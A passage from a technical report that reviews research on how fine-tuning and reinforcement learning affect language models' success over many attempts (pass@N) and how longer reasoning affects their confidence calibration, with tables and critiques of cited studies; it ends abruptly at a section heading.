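Late in the first pass through the training data, further training on the easiest problems would have made test performance worse. Chen and colleagues calculated, at two points in that pass, how a small update on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect test performance at N = 256. Early on, problems at every level helped. Near the end, the easiest level hurt performance and the second-easiest no longer helped. The model was already more confident on easy problems, so there was little coverage left to gain from them. The calculation covers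 only the immediate effect of one update, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the easy problems.

### A loss function for N attempts

If a user will make N attempts, the developer can train for success within N attempts. Chen and colleagues call this direct coverage optimization (DCO). Its loss is the negative logarithm of pass@N for a training example:

ℓ = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

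At N = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to p is

dℓ/dp = −N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing one by the other shows that DCO multiplies the ordinary update for each example by

F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

| Probability of the correct answer (p) | F at N = 256 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.88 |
| 0.004 (1/256) | 0.58 |
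| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000000005 |

A problem that the model solves on one run in ten therefore has almost no further influence on training. This makes sense for a user with 256 attempts, because all of them would fail in only about two of every trillion sets of 256. Problems the model solves far less often keep nearly their full influence.

Training with DCO at N = 256 kept the Llama model much less confident. Results were best when N in training was close to the number of attempts allowed in the test, and models trained for large N did worse than others when they had only a few attempts, so a developer has to know the user's budget in advance to benefit fully.

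### Results with chains of reasoning

The harm was much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on worked solutions to the same problems, using either cross-entropy or a version of DCO with N = 64.

| Passes | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
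| 3 | DCO | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With cross-entropy, pass@64 was almost ten points higher after five passes than after one. The small drop between the third and fifth passes is within the margin of error. DCO still added 3.4 points to pass@64 by the end, but lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points.

DCO also requires more computation when the model uses chains of reasoning, because the loss depends on the answer probability, which Chen and colleagues estimated from 64 sampled chains per training example. They estimated that this sampling took about ten times as much computation as the training update.

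These models are weak by current standards. Qwen3-8B solves more than 80% of MATH-500 in one run, so repeated attempts can add much less. The results show how overconfidence can limit pass@N, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a strong model.

### Formal proofs

Theorem proving suits repeated attempts better, because a proof checker can reliably verify each proof without an answer key. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean one step at a time. On MiniF2F, a standard test, applying DCO to whole proofs raised the share of theorems proved within about 4,000 attempts only from 37.4% to 38.7%.

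The researchers then applied the loss to each step, with a setting, N_eff, that discourages the model from giving any step a probability much above 1/N_eff. A larger N_eff makes the model try more alternatives at every step, but makes long proofs harder to complete. If each step has a probability of 1/8, a four-step proof has a probability of 1/4,096, so even 4,000 attempts will often miss it.

The best single settings raised the success rate from 55.6% to 56.5% on 2,000 theorems from Lean's library and from 37.4% to 39.5% on MiniF2F. The first gain is small enough to be chance. Pooling the attempts of five models with different settings gave 62.2% and 43.6%. With the same total number of attempts, the cross-entropy model reached 57.0% and 39.5%. The gain from pooling may come from varying how widely the models search, but the comparison doesn't include five cross-entropy models trained from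 different random seeds, which might also have found different proofs.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a model that becomes too narrow during fine-tuning may learn less from reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this on programming problems. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO. Before GRPO, the longest fine-tuning gave the best pass@1, at 18.7% compared with 15.1% for the shortest. During GRPO, the model with the shortest fine-tuning reached a pass@10 of 80.6%, while the one with the longest reached only 48.1%.

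Their explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per group, more than half the groups are uninformative once the chance of success falls below 8.3%. The Qwen model with the longest fine-tuning dropped below that level early in GRPO. A larger DeepSeek model stayed far above it, and its results after GRPO hardly depended on the length of fine-tuning.

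The size of the effect is uncertain. The 80.6% and 48.1% are peak scores during training, based on 20 samples for each of 40 problems. When Aphale and Liu evaluated the trained models with 128 samples per problem, the figures were 59.7% and 55.3%. Before GRPO, pass@10 had risen rather than fallen with longer fine-tuning, from 66.3% to 70.0%.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

RLVR also concentrates probability, for reasons covered earlier, so it might lower pass@N too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RLVR models with their base models (the same models before RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with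 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't teach it new ones. With enough attempts, the base model could solve almost every competition problem that the RLVR model solved, and it gave fairly high probability to the RLVR model's solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@N for every N tested.

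Pass@N improved slightly when the RLVR model's temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's, but the gap between the two models remained. Randomness added at every token can't easily restore a particular line of reasoning that training has made very unlikely.

### How large the losses are

Later work suggests that the losses are real for some models but smaller and less general than they appeared in the first plots. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four appeared to fall behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts. The evidence was strong enough to support both an early lead and a later loss for only one of the four, and even that result did not hold after correcting for the number of models tested.

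The token budget also affects how a base model compares with its RLVR version. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its runs, and its RLVR version, DeepScaleR, did so on 12.2%. DeepScaleR led by 19.1 points with one attempt and by 0.5 points with 64. When Yang raised the cap to about 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's lead with one attempt shrank to 7.6 points, and it fell 1.5 points behind with 64. The lower cap had hidden this deficit by cutting off more of the base model's runs.

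Yang then tested four RLVR models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with the higher cap.

| RLVR model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Statistically supported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
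| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Even the two smaller models were reliably ahead for up to about ten attempts, so most users who can sample only a few answers would be better off with the RLVR version. Other tests did not establish a loss, but this is weaker evidence because small losses are hard to detect. Yang estimates that one earlier test, with 1,000 problems and 256 runs on each, had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of 0.9 points.

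Yang also trained models from a single base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, who compared shorter fine-tuning with longer fine-tuning, not with no fine-tuning.

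### Which problems a model loses

Yang found that RLVR made most hard problems easier, and that the entire drop in performance with many attempts per problem came from the 2% to 3% of problems the base model had solved that the trained model never solved. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 runs. After RLVR, the ProRL model solved one of the problems in 105 runs and the other in none.

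On the problems it lost, the trained model nearly always finished its reasoning and gave an answer, usually the same wrong one. More attempts can't help when the model has settled on one wrong answer. Yang gave it the start of a correct solution written by the base model, but even with 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, it still failed most of these problems. This result is the most direct evidence that overconfidence causes the losses.

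*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can lose the ability to solve some problems during training. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its runs, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time, and GRPO then gets no direct signal from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the correct solution even rarer.

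Zhou tested a simple remedy. If the base model failed a training problem in all eight attempts, training no longer rewarded answers to that problem and instead penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on it. The table gives the results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
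| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protected problems | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Plain GRPO lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than one point, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The remedy's 4.7-point gain over plain GRPO is clearer because it appeared in all three runs. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost 654 of the rarely solved problems but only 201 problems overall. These counts can't describe the same set of problems, so the benchmark scores are more reliable evidence.

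### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) argues that raising pass@1 always lowers success on some problems. In Liu's model, training only changes how often a language model uses each of several strategies. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, using one more often must reduce success on the problems that need another. If the answers in the two-answer example are replaced by strategies, moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.8 raises pass@1 from 50% to 68% but lowers the chance of solving a problem that needs the second strategy from 50% to 20%.

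The base model is certain to overtake the trained one at large N only if the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success. There is no loss if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the proof partly assumes this by holding each strategy's success rate fixed. The proof does not cover a model that learns to carry out a strategy more reliably or combines two into a new one.

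In at least one clear case, RLVR improved results even with many attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLVR. The RLVR version solved more problems at every number of attempts tested. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the supervised version. It solved 33 problems that the supervised version did not, and missed one that the supervised version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so a much larger budget might close it.

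### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a high pass@N on mathematics without being able to solve the problems. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested models on probability questions whose answers took only 30 values. Random guessing would find the correct answer within 100 attempts 97% of the time. With about 8,000 attempts, the base model gave the correct answer to every question at least once.

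The same problem affects one of the tests by Chen and colleagues. Their Llama model, answering without reasoning, had a pass@4k of 80.5% on AIME 2024 after one pass through the training data and 35.8% after four. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the correct answer about 98% of the time. The drop shows that the model's guesses became less varied, but it is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

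Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least some threshold τ. They show that pass@N is an average of this share over all thresholds, weighted by N(1 − τ)^(N−1). At N = 256, thresholds below 1% get 92% of the weight, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds. On five kinds of problem that differed from the training data, the base model solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, and a version trained with GRPO solved 12.0% that reliably.

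Guessing can't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 simple word problems that a base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. A lucky success is good enough for a user who needs a working program, but it shouldn't count in a measure of reasoning ability.

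### Reinforcement learning for several attempts

Reinforcement learning can also reward success within several attempts. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas for one such method, Pass@k Training, which rewards small sets of answers drawn from a larger group. In a group of eight answers scored in sets of four, a single correct answer gets an advantage of +1.00. If four of the eight are correct, each gets only +0.12. If five or more are correct, there is no update, because every set of four contains at least one correct answer. Plain GRPO gives +2.65 to a single correct answer and +1.00 to each of four, so it keeps reinforcing answers the model already finds easily. Pass@k Training therefore has much the same effect as the factor F in DCO.

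Another approach trains the model to continue from unfamiliar starting points. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, had a smaller model begin some solutions during training and the larger model finish them. In their main tests, they did this for 20% of training questions. Pass@N was generally higher than with plain GRPO, and the advantage grew with N.

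Keeping a model's entropy high does not reliably make repeated attempts more useful, because the model can vary its wording and still reach the same wrong answer. Jin and colleagues kept a model's entropy near its starting level throughout RLVR, and its final accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than without this control. But across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from −0.32 to 0.59.

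### What fails without a checker

Without a checker, spreading probability across answers can make the final answer much less accurate. In the two-answer example, sampling the first answer on 54% of runs gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. But a user relying on a majority vote among those ten runs would be right only 56% of the time, because the less likely answer would often win by chance. A model that always gave the first answer would be right 80% of the time. Training a model for pass@N therefore makes sense only if the user can identify the correct answers.

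An imperfect checker can also limit the gain from repeated attempts when correct answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If half of the model's answers are correct, the accepted answer is correct 99% of the time. If only 1% are correct, the accepted answer is correct about half the time. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

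## Whether longer reasoning makes confidence better or worse

Compute can also go into a longer chain of reasoning instead of more attempts. Models trained to reason usually give more accurate confidence estimates when they reason before answering than when they answer immediately. Making them reason past their normal stopping point has shown little further benefit. On obscure factual questions, extra reasoning has sometimes raised calibration error while barely improving accuracy.

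These results are compatible because the overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it narrows when accuracy rises more than confidence does. If a larger token budget raises accuracy from 40% to 60% and mean confidence from 85% to 90%, the gap falls from 45 points to 30. If accuracy stays at 40%, the same rise in confidence widens the gap to 50 points.

### Reasoning models and ordinary chat models

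*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

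Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results in the published tables, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out either model still gives 27 of 30. But the comparison of Qwen3 with and without thinking, which should be the cleanest, isn't reliable.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models are better calibrated. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with one clear answer, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the chat version (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246).

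The two versions also differ in training, so stronger evidence comes from changing the reasoning chain within one model. Yoon and colleagues did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They removed the chain or had GPT-4.1 rewrite it, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again.

| Chain before the answer | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
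|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |

Assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level on NonambigQA, its mean confidence was about 82% without a reasoning chain and 69% with the original chain. Accuracy rose by only three points, so most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. Rewriting the chains to contain only support for the final answer raised confidence to about 84%. Deleting the hedging words also raised confidence, but it improved the ranking of answers by confidence, so the hedges had lowered the model's confidence without helping to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

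Ordinary chat models can become better calibrated in the same way. When the chat version of GLM-4 was given three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning, its expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126. The ECE of two other chat models fell by only 0.04 to 0.05.

Yoon and colleagues also stopped chains at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and asked for an answer and confidence at each. Calibration generally improved steadily along the chains of reasoning models but not along those of chat models. When they forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" to a finished chain, calibration did not consistently improve further.

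### Forced reasoning on DeepSeek

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested the same R1-Distill model on 270 questions, about half factual and half mathematical. They cut off the model's reasoning when it reached the token budget, and added "Wait" if it would have ended sooner. The table compares an immediate answer, an answer after 200 tokens of reasoning, and ten immediate answers scored by semantic entropy. The ten answers together used about as many tokens as the 200-token chain.

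| Questions | Method | Mean tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Immediate answer, stated confidence | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | 200-token chain, stated confidence | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Ten answers, semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Immediate answer, stated confidence | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | 200-token chain, stated confidence | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
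| Mathematical | Ten answers, semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, the reasoning chain hardly changed accuracy but made confidence much more informative. Confidence based on the ten short answers was even better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, though each method was scored on its own answers. In mathematics, the short answers were wrong three quarters of the time, and those errors may have been easier to detect.

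The model remained overconfident, which AUROC doesn't show because it measures only ranking. With several hundred tokens of reasoning, its accuracy over all questions reached 63%, and it stated about 95% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Its mean confidence was therefore about 89%, or 26 points above its accuracy.

In *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025), Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme also found that more compute during reasoning improved results when models could decline questions on which their confidence was low.

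Podolak and Verma argue that DeepSeek cannot usefully estimate its own uncertainty until it has written out alternatives. To test this, they had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read DeepSeek's reasoning chains, list the candidate answers in each, and estimate how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, the entropy of these estimates detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

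The text of a chain therefore contains enough information to produce an equally good score. But DeepSeek's confidence may not come only from the text. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. The probes described earlier also showed that other models' activations contained information about success before those models had written anything.

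### Effort settings on commercial models

Users of commercial models usually control reasoning length through an effort setting. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at high effort than at low, but its ECE differed by only 0.002. That is well within the noise, since the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.027 at low effort and 0.019 at high. If the Brier gain is real, it probably came from better discrimination.

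*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. It tested the effect of reasoning effort on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which stated a numerical confidence on question sets with answer keys. Averaged over the sets, however, calibration improved with effort. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points, confidence rose by about five points, roughly half as much as accuracy.

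Longer reasoning harmed calibration on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose slightly and expected calibration error (ECE) rose much more. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that never learned a fact can't work it out by thinking longer. Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning raised confidence in wrong answers.

Mean confidence in wrong answers can rise with reasoning effort even if the model becomes no more confident in any particular wrong answer, because effort changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong at low effort. On 20 of them it makes a slip and states 60% confidence, and on the other 20 it has learned something false and states 90%. Its mean confidence in wrong answers is 75%. If high effort fixes all the slips and changes nothing else, the mean rises to 90%. A fair comparison would use only the questions that the model gets wrong at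 both settings.

A model can also use extra reasoning to criticise a finished answer. Mei and colleagues gave each chain of reasoning back to the model in a new session and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. In one example, a model dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. In the new session, the model noted that the chain rested on biographical guesswork and lowered the figure to 20%.

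Neutrally asking models to review the reasoning chain slightly raised average ECE on the three hardest question sets, while asking them to find flaws lowered it. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse. Asking for flaws would probably lower confidence in right answers too, which alone reduces an overconfident model's ECE. AUROC would show whether the review also helped to identify errors.

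### Intervals and unfinished runs

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, measured overconfidence using intervals instead of stated probabilities. They had nine reasoning models estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and give a 95% interval for each. A calibrated model's intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time, but these models' intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. Higher effort made the intervals wider, but across all models it had no significant effect on how often they contained the true value.

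Their results also show how a tight cap on reasoning length can make a model look better than it is. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, they set effort by limiting the length of the reasoning chain.

| Cap on reasoning | No usable answer | Median error of usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 88.8% | 5.9% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| 16,000 tokens | 0% | 24.2% |

The smallest budget appears to give the most accurate estimates because the model finished only the easiest ninth of the questions. Dropping unfinished runs could likewise make longer reasoning seem to harm calibration, when the longer budget only let the model finish harder questions.

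### Predicting experts' confidence

The most widely cited evidence that longer reasoning makes confidence worse comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which measures how well language models predict experts' confidence, not how confident the models are in their own answers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches labels such as "medium confidence" to statements in its reports. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth removed the labels from 300 statements and had models predict them. They scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and compared the average prediction with the experts' average.

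As the thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions went from 6% too high to 21.3% too high. The paper doesn't state what these percentages are relative to. On a second set, which covered the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

A model can overrate the evidence for a statement without being overconfident in its own answer. For example, it might predict "high" where the experts wrote "medium", but give that prediction only a 40% chance of being right. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask models how confident they were in their own answers, so their result doesn't conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues.

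More reasoning didn't reliably improve the predictions either. Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% at the best small budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the early gain could be chance, but the later drop is less likely to be. Giving a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a search engine raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. But the published reports print the labels beside the statements, so some searches may have found the answer.

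### The lock-in argument

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) gives a four-premise argument predicting that longer reasoning should cause overconfidence. It uses questions like how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The tempting answer is ten, because the frog gains one metre a day. The correct answer is eight, because the frog starts the eighth day at 7 metres and reaches the top before it can slide back.

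1. Early in the chain, the model settles on a hypothesis, such as ten days.
2. The model writes each token in light of everything before it, so later tokens increasingly support the hypothesis.
3. The more support the chain contains, the higher the confidence the model states.
4. Whether the final answer is right depends only on the early hypothesis, which later reasoning doesn't change.

If all four are true, confidence rises with the length of the chain while accuracy stays constant, so the gap widens.

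Later reasoning sometimes changes the answer. In the DeepSeek experiment, accuracy rose from 41% to 63% on the same questions, so the answer must have changed on at least 22% of them. This isn't a perfect test, because an immediate answer might differ from the hypothesis a reasoning chain would have started with. But the 22-point gain is hard to explain if reasoning only defends a first guess. Hiremath and Hiremath also accept that real models can revise a hypothesis.

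On factual questions, by contrast, accuracy barely changes along the chain, so the answers may be mostly fixed from the start. The argument predicts rising confidence in that case, but R1-Distill's confidence fell, so the argument must fail somewhere else, probably in its claim that support keeps growing. A model conditions on its whole chain, including any doubts and contradictions it has written since the first guess. If a chain about the frog lists the days one by one, the line that puts it at 10 metres on day eight makes "ten days" a less likely conclusion. The proof by Hiremath and Hiremath can't establish that support keeps growing, because it assumes that each token is at least as likely as the last to support the hypothesis.

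The link between one-sided support and high confidence has better evidence. When GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives from R1-Distill's chains, confidence rose sharply and accuracy hardly moved, as lock-in predicts for a chain that contains only support for its conclusion. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong runs agree more often also fits the theory. Lock-in is therefore a plausible account of some chains, but it doesn't follow from the way models generate text.

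### The data offered for lock-in

Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, with prompts that asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or a full exploration with checks. These prompts stand in for token budgets, but nothing capped the length of the responses. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and the reported gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | ECE | Reported gap | Implied mean confidence |
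|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 | 95% |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 | 98% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 | 99% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 | 98% |

ECE can't be smaller than the gap when both are computed on the same responses, but in this table it is smaller in every row, by a factor of 17 in the last. At least one column must contain a mistake or come from different responses. The text also describes the gap as above 0.25 at every budget, but in the table it is 0.25 or lower at two of them.

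Neither column supports lock-in, which Hiremath and Hiremath define as an ECE that first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. Their ECE rises and then falls, from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. If the gap column is the correct one, heavy reasoning halved the gap, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence was already too close to 100% to rise much.

Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and those cover both Llama-3.1-8B and a larger model tested without reasoning. The rest included refusals and hedged replies, so dropping them probably raised the measured confidence, possibly by different amounts for different prompts.

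### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state how likely it is to succeed before it starts. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two kinds of confidence by what the model has seen. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, x the question, z the chain and y the answer:

before = P(c = 1 | x)

after = P(c = 1 | x, z, y)

These correspond to the two questions distinguished early in this report, whether the model will solve a problem and whether a given answer is right. They are linked by a rule of probability. Averaged over all the chains the model might write, the ideal confidence afterwards equals the ideal confidence before:

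E[after | x] = before

In the factor problem, an ideal forecast of 50% becomes 100% on half the runs and 0% on the rest, which still averages 50%. Good reasoning should therefore move confidence up on some runs and down on others. If a model's confidence rises on average from the earlier forecast to the later one, its forecasts are miscalibrated at one or both points.

This rule applies to a forecast of how well the model will do after reasoning. It doesn't apply to confidence in an answer given without reasoning. That confidence can reasonably be lower, because such answers are more often wrong.

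Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to estimate both the share of runs on a question that succeed and the chance that a particular run succeeds. The models receive the usual reward for a correct answer, minus a squared penalty for the gap between each estimate and the actual result.

On mathematics problems like those used in training, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the researchers' version of RLCR and 0.211 for plain RLVR. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about one point below plain RLVR. The researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report, so these figures may be slightly too favorable. The ECE figures also measure only the confidence stated after reasoning, not how good the forecast was.

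On three other question sets, reasoning moved the smaller model's confidence slightly in the right direction. Confidence rose by 5.0 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. About 35% of answers were right on average across the sets, so the rises and falls nearly cancel when weighted by how often each kind of answer occurred, as the rule requires. An ideal judge of the finished answer would have changed its confidence much more in both directions.

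Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether each figure needs its own. Swapping raised ECE on the three unfamiliar sets for both models. The smaller model's ECE rose from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. On the familiar mathematics problems, swapping made almost no difference to the smaller model.

Even the better SimpleQA result leaves a large error. The smaller model answered 5% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.163, while a constant answer of 5% confidence would have scored 0.048. Training for both kinds of confidence reduced overconfidence on questions about obscure facts, but the model's stated confidence still didn't reflect that it would get nearly all of them wrong.

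### Longer chains and harder questions

When a model chooses its own length, it tends to write more on harder questions, so its longer answers can be more overconfident even when the extra reasoning reduces overconfidence. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions, with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy, and 8,000 tokens on hard ones, with 80% confidence and 50% accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 points for the short answers and 30 for the long ones. But if the model would have been still 80% confident and only 30% accurate on the hard questions after 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning reduced its gap on them from 50 points to 30.

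The studies above avoid this particular error by comparing budgets on the same questions, but they changed the length in different ways.

| Study | How length changed | What confidence was about | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Cutting finished chains | The model's answer | Better calibration |
| Yoon and colleagues | Forcing finished chains to continue | The model's answer | No consistent change |
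| Podolak and Verma | Cutting or forcing, to a set length | The model's answer | Better ranking |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Effort setting | The model's answer | ECE about the same |
| Mei and colleagues | Effort setting | The model's answer | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Hobor and colleagues | Effort setting or cap | An interval for a statistic | No consistent change |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Cap | The experts' label | Higher predicted labels |

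Cutting a chain short removes reasoning that the model would otherwise have generated. Forcing the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped often adds only another check of the same answer. Most of the gain in DeepSeek's AUROC came within the first 500 tokens, where the budget mainly gave the model room to consider alternatives. This is consistent with the results of Yoon and colleagues, who found no clear gain when they extended complete chains.

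### A controlled test

A better experiment would use one model, one set of questions and one way of asking for confidence. The researchers would record complete reasoning chains, cut copies of each at fixed points, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and ask the model for an answer and a confidence at the end of each copy. The original chain would continue without the request, so that stating a confidence early could not influence the later reasoning.

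Following the same chains also makes small effects easier to detect. With 1,000 questions, if one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about one percentage point. Comparing two separate groups of 1,000 questions would give a standard error of about two points when accuracy is near 50%.

The researchers would keep every question in the analysis at every budget and count unfinished runs the same way throughout. They would then sort the chains by whether and how the answer changed. If lock-in occurs, confidence should rise from one point to the next when the model keeps the same wrong answer. Averaging confidence over all wrong answers can't test this, because the easier errors disappear as the budget grows.

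Two further conditions would separate the causes. In the first, the model would be forced to continue some finished chains, to measure the effect of forced length. In the second, the prompt would state the token cap in advance, since a model told it has 500 tokens may plan differently from one whose longer chain is cut off at 500. The cut chains would show how added reasoning affects confidence, while a user with a fixed token budget could learn what to expect from the runs with announced caps.

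## Using confidence to divide a fixed budget

A user with many questions and a fixed amount of compute can use confidence to help decide which questions need more runs and which runs aren't worth finishing. Rules based on agreement between runs have matched the accuracy of large votes with a fraction of the runs, because on most questions the runs soon agree. But they agree just as soon when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so these rules assign few runs to some of the questions it gets wrong.

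### Thirty runs for three questions

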